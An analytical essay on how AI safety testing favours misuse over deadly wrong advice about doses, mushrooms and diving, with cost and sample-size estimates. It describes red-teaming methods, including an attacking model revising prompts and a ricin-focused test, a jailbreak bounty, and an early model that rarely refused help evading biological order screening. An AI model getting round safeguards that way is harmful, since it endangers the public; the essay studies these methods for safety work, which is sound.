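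The law also shapes the cards. Anthropic uses outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework deals with "systemic" risks, so a company could have to write more pages about weapons than about wrong doses, even if it believed that wrong doses kill more people.

Even with all these faults, the gap is too large for page layout to explain. In Anthropic's card, misuse and misbehaviour together take up at least 35 times as many pages as wrong answers, and in the first 70 pages of OpenAI's, they take up about 20 times as many.

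### What the standard tests count as harm

The categories in public AI safety benchmarks are another indication of priorities, because they show which harms the designers thought of. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the risk categories in safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks into a list of 15. One of these, "high-stakes advice", covers medical, legal and financial advice and mental health crises. The other 14 cover topics such as weapons, fraud, hate and copyright. Similarly, one of the 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, is "specialized advice".

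Medical advice is one of 57 subcategories in *HarmProfile*, beside trademark misuse and spam, and there are none for foraging, diving or generators. High-stakes advice accounts for 4,591 of the 80,539 harmful texts that Ma and colleagues collected, or 5.7%, but even that share overstates the attention given to accidental errors. They collected the texts by giving AI agents tasks that required examples of harmful content, so the models wrote bad medical advice because the task called for it. A model could do badly on that test and never give a parent the wrong dose by accident, or do well and still give one.

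The health tests come much closer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations. According to Digital Watch, its doctors' criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness, and sending people to medical care when they need it. OpenAI reports HealthBench results in the Astra card and again in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). After finding that it had misconfigured the first test, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication. But HealthBench covers the whole of health, and it detected wrong doses barely better than chance. Mushrooms, diving and generators fall mostly or entirely outside it.

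OpenAI's cards have a separate chapter on hallucinations, and its one subsection measures "performance in cases flagged by users". Those cases are useful for finding common mistakes but are a poor guide to deadly ones, because users can flag only the errors they notice. The parent who draws up 7.5 mL of the stronger syrup doesn't know there is an error to report. A test set built from users' complaints will contain many invented train times and hardly any answers that could kill before the user notices the mistake.

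Another reason OpenAI's main safety benchmark could miss these errors is that it scores each reply by whether OpenAI's safety policies allow it, and a polite answer with the wrong number of millilitres probably breaks no policy. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgmental caveats. That is mostly welcome, but somebody should check that Astra still gives useful warnings. It seems to for mushrooms, since all of its wrong answers in Quesma's free-answer test asked for more evidence.

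Numbers of test cases are easy to compare, but they are a poor measure of labour. OpenAI checked Astra for misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which it describes as its most comprehensive alignment test, used thousands of simulated scenarios according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and roughly 2,000 according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Both tests have far more cases than a typical test of mushroom photos, but a computer runs them, whereas a doctor may need several minutes to judge one answer about a medicine.

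Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, have also favoured misuse over wrong advice. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single trick prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Bounties suit such faults because the company can easily check whether the trick works. An open bounty for wrong advice would attract thousands of trivial claims, so the lack of one would be weak evidence of neglect. A narrower offer might work, such as paying for each everyday question that reliably produces a wrong dose without a warning.

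### A laboratory for biology, but no kitchen for syrup

Researchers have also studied misuse under more realistic conditions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The result is already a poor guide to current models, since Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But the design is excellent, because the participants had to do the physical work themselves, and many people who can get a good answer from a chatbot can't carry it out.

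The best studies of doses and mushrooms didn't observe what laypeople do with an AI's answer when they measure a dose or cook a mushroom. Draelos and colleagues had doctors grade the answers, and Quesma counted wrong names for photos. Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 laypeople, but those people only imagined being ill, and they chose between resting and calling an ambulance, not between doses of 3.6 and 7.5 mL.

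The syrup trial suggested earlier, in which parents draw up a dose from a labelled bottle of water, would not need a biology laboratory. It would measure how many people notice a wrong answer before acting on it, which is the figure the ranking lacks most. The trial of novices addressed the matching question for misuse, which is whether an AI answer changes what people manage to do.

### Testers find what their instructions name

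Dividing a red-teaming budget by topic matters only if testers look for the right thing within each topic. Feffer and colleagues tested how much testers' instructions affect what they find. They took real instructions from five red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set to ask for one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

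For each version, an attacking AI model wrote 100 prompts and tried them on five openly available models. If a prompt failed, the attacker read the reply and revised the prompt. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as a success for the attacker. After removing failed runs, the researchers had 20,812 results. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | More specific | Most specific |
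|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (people's control over their own choices) | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions therefore helped in only one case. For physical harm, they may have failed to help partly because precise requests set off the models' refusals. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm" and about 5% of the time when they were narrower.

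Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). Instructions with worked examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but instructions with formal definitions of harm succeeded less often than those without (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones.

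The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the others, because these features varied only between the five original sets, which also differed in other ways. The study used no human testers, and a single AI judge scored everything. The main patterns still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target.

The study narrows "physical harm" to "loss of life", and then to step-by-step instructions for making ricin, a poison. Running a generator in a garage can also kill, but an attacker who has just read about ricin is unlikely to ask about it. The attacker also counts a reply as a success when the model complies with a harmful request, so the method hardly covers wrong answers to innocent questions.

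Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned, so a clean report is not evidence that a model gives safe advice on medicines. They also want developers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them. Outsiders would then learn far more about developers' priorities than they can from a page count, and it would cost developers nothing.

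To find deadly wrong answers, the instructions might tell a tester to pose as a parent with a feverish child and one bottle of syrup, ask in ordinary words, leave out the syrup's strength, and calculate the right dose before reading the reply. Attacks succeeded more often when testers were given examples, which suggests including two or three real errors in the instructions. Nobody has tested whether examples also help when testers ask plain questions.

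### How many tests a topic needs

Once a topic is on the budget, the number of tests depends on how rare an error the developer wants to find. If a fraction p of answers contain the error, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that must be no more than 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For an error in one answer per 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests, close to the 3,000 obtained by using the rule of three in reverse (3 ÷ 0.001).

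| True error rate | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Quesma's 3,240 answers included one mushroom error that came without a warning. A test of 300 answers would have had only a 9% chance of catching an error that rare.

The formula assumes that a grader recognises the error every time. If graders catch only 70% of wrong doses, the error seems rarer than it is, and finding it takes 4,279 tests instead of 2,995. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred versions of one question about the same bottle may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more information than one test.

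Testers can find dangerous errors with far fewer tests if they choose the questions well. Suppose, as in the ranking, that one in 100 mushrooms people ask about contains amatoxins, and that the chatbot calls one in ten of those edible. To be reasonably sure of finding the error, a tester would need 2,995 photos if they were a random sample of users' photos, but only 29 if they all showed mushrooms with amatoxins. The tester could then multiply the error rate on those mushrooms by one in 100 to estimate how often real users get the dangerous answer. For doses, a tester could similarly ask only questions that leave out the strength of the syrup or give a child's weight without units.

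A developer who finds one wrong dose in 2,995 answers knows the problem exists and can start fixing the answer, but can't tell how common such errors are. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 100,000 to one in 540, which is too wide a range for comparing two topics.

### Dividing 200 hours

Suppose a developer has 200 hours to test for accidental harm. At two minutes per answer, a person can check 1,500 answers in each block of 50 hours. The ranking's central guesses are 11 deaths a year from wrong doses, 0.9 from mushrooms and 0.4 from diving. The developer also needs to guess how many of those deaths each block would prevent.

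This example uses invented percentages. For doses, it assumes that the first block leads to fixes that prevent 20% of the deaths, and that each further block prevents half as many as the one before. There are many ways to get a dose wrong, and the testers will find the common ones first. For mushrooms and diving, it assumes that the first block prevents half the deaths, because one rule can cover most of the topic, and that the second prevents another 10%.

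| Block of testing | Doses | Mushrooms | Diving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 hours | 2.2 deaths averted a year | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Second 50 hours | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Third 50 hours | 0.55 | almost none | almost none |
| Fourth 50 hours | 0.28 | almost none | almost none |

The developer should assign each block of hours to the topic where it averts the most deaths per hour. The first three blocks go to doses. The fourth goes to mushrooms, where it averts more deaths per hour than a fourth block on doses would. This allocation averts 4.3 deaths a year. Splitting the 200 hours equally among the three topics would avert about 3.3. Using all 200 on mushrooms, because they rank first per wrong answer, would avert at most 0.9.

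The red-teaming budget follows the ranking by total deaths at first, then departs from it as the easy fixes run out. Diving gets no hours until the developer has more to allocate, even though wrong answers about it kill people.

The plan depends on uncertain estimates. The plausible range for deaths from wrong doses is 0.2 to 700 a year. At the bottom of that range, the first 50 hours spent on doses would avert 0.04 deaths a year, and mushrooms and diving would both come before doses. A sensible developer would spend the first 20 hours or so on a small test of each topic, count the real questions in its own records, and then recalculate the table.

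### Whether the budget should follow the ranking

The ranking leaves out misuse and misbehaviour, which might kill very many people at once. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses the chatbot to cause a million deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, about eight times the total for doses, mushrooms and diving. Many people would also consider a million deaths in one disaster worse than a million deaths in separate accidents, because of the harm to the society that survived.

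That is a strong reason for a large misuse budget, but not necessarily for spending the next 200 hours on misuse. To match the 4.3 deaths averted above, those hours would have to cut the risk of disaster by 4.3%. The first 200 hours of misuse testing might well do that, but another 200 probably won't after many teams have already worked on the problem. The assumed chance of disaster is also a guess. If it were one in a million, the expected toll would be one death a year, so even eliminating the risk would avert fewer deaths than the hours spent on advice.

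Testing is worth most where it changes what the developer does, as it did in a recent case of misuse testing. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection, but it came within about three weeks of the discovery. No comparable response is visible for dose testing, and 200 hours of it would save nobody if developers didn't act on the results.

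Some topics also need less testing than their death toll suggests, because a developer already knows the fix. For example, it could train a model never to call a wild mushroom edible from a photo. If 299 tests then found no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule in fewer than about 1 in 100 answers. A similar rule wouldn't work for questions about doses, because people need the number. An app that another company builds on the model could also lose the protection, so the developer would have to test those apps too.

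A more capable model can produce more confident errors, which weakens the case for directing scarce safety work to misuse. That case rests on better models making fewer mistakes while the danger of misuse grows as they improve. There is a lot of truth in this, as the progress in triage and in mushroom identification suggests. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when answering factual questions from memory, declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, with about the same overall score. That is acceptable on a quiz, but for a person with an unknown mushroom, "I don't know" is much safer than a wrong name.

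Kempermann and colleagues make the case for shifting some effort. They argue that existing safety tests concentrate on dangers that are the same for everyone, such as weapons and manipulation, and call tests of whether advice is safe for the individual who follows it "underdeveloped". Because so little of this testing has been done, the first hours spent on it are likely to reveal the most problems. These harms also require no malicious user or unlikely chain of events, since people ask about doses every day and some of the answers are wrong.

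Following the ranking wouldn't cost much. Checking 2,995 dose answers at two minutes each takes about 100 hours. Kempermann and colleagues paid people with professional experience in health or finance £11.20 an hour to invent user profiles. At that rate the whole test would cost about £1,120, or £11,200 with a clinical toxicologist paid ten times as much. A program that calculates the right dose from the patient's weight and the medicine's strength could check most of the answers for almost nothing, so the toxicologist would only need to read the ones that fail.
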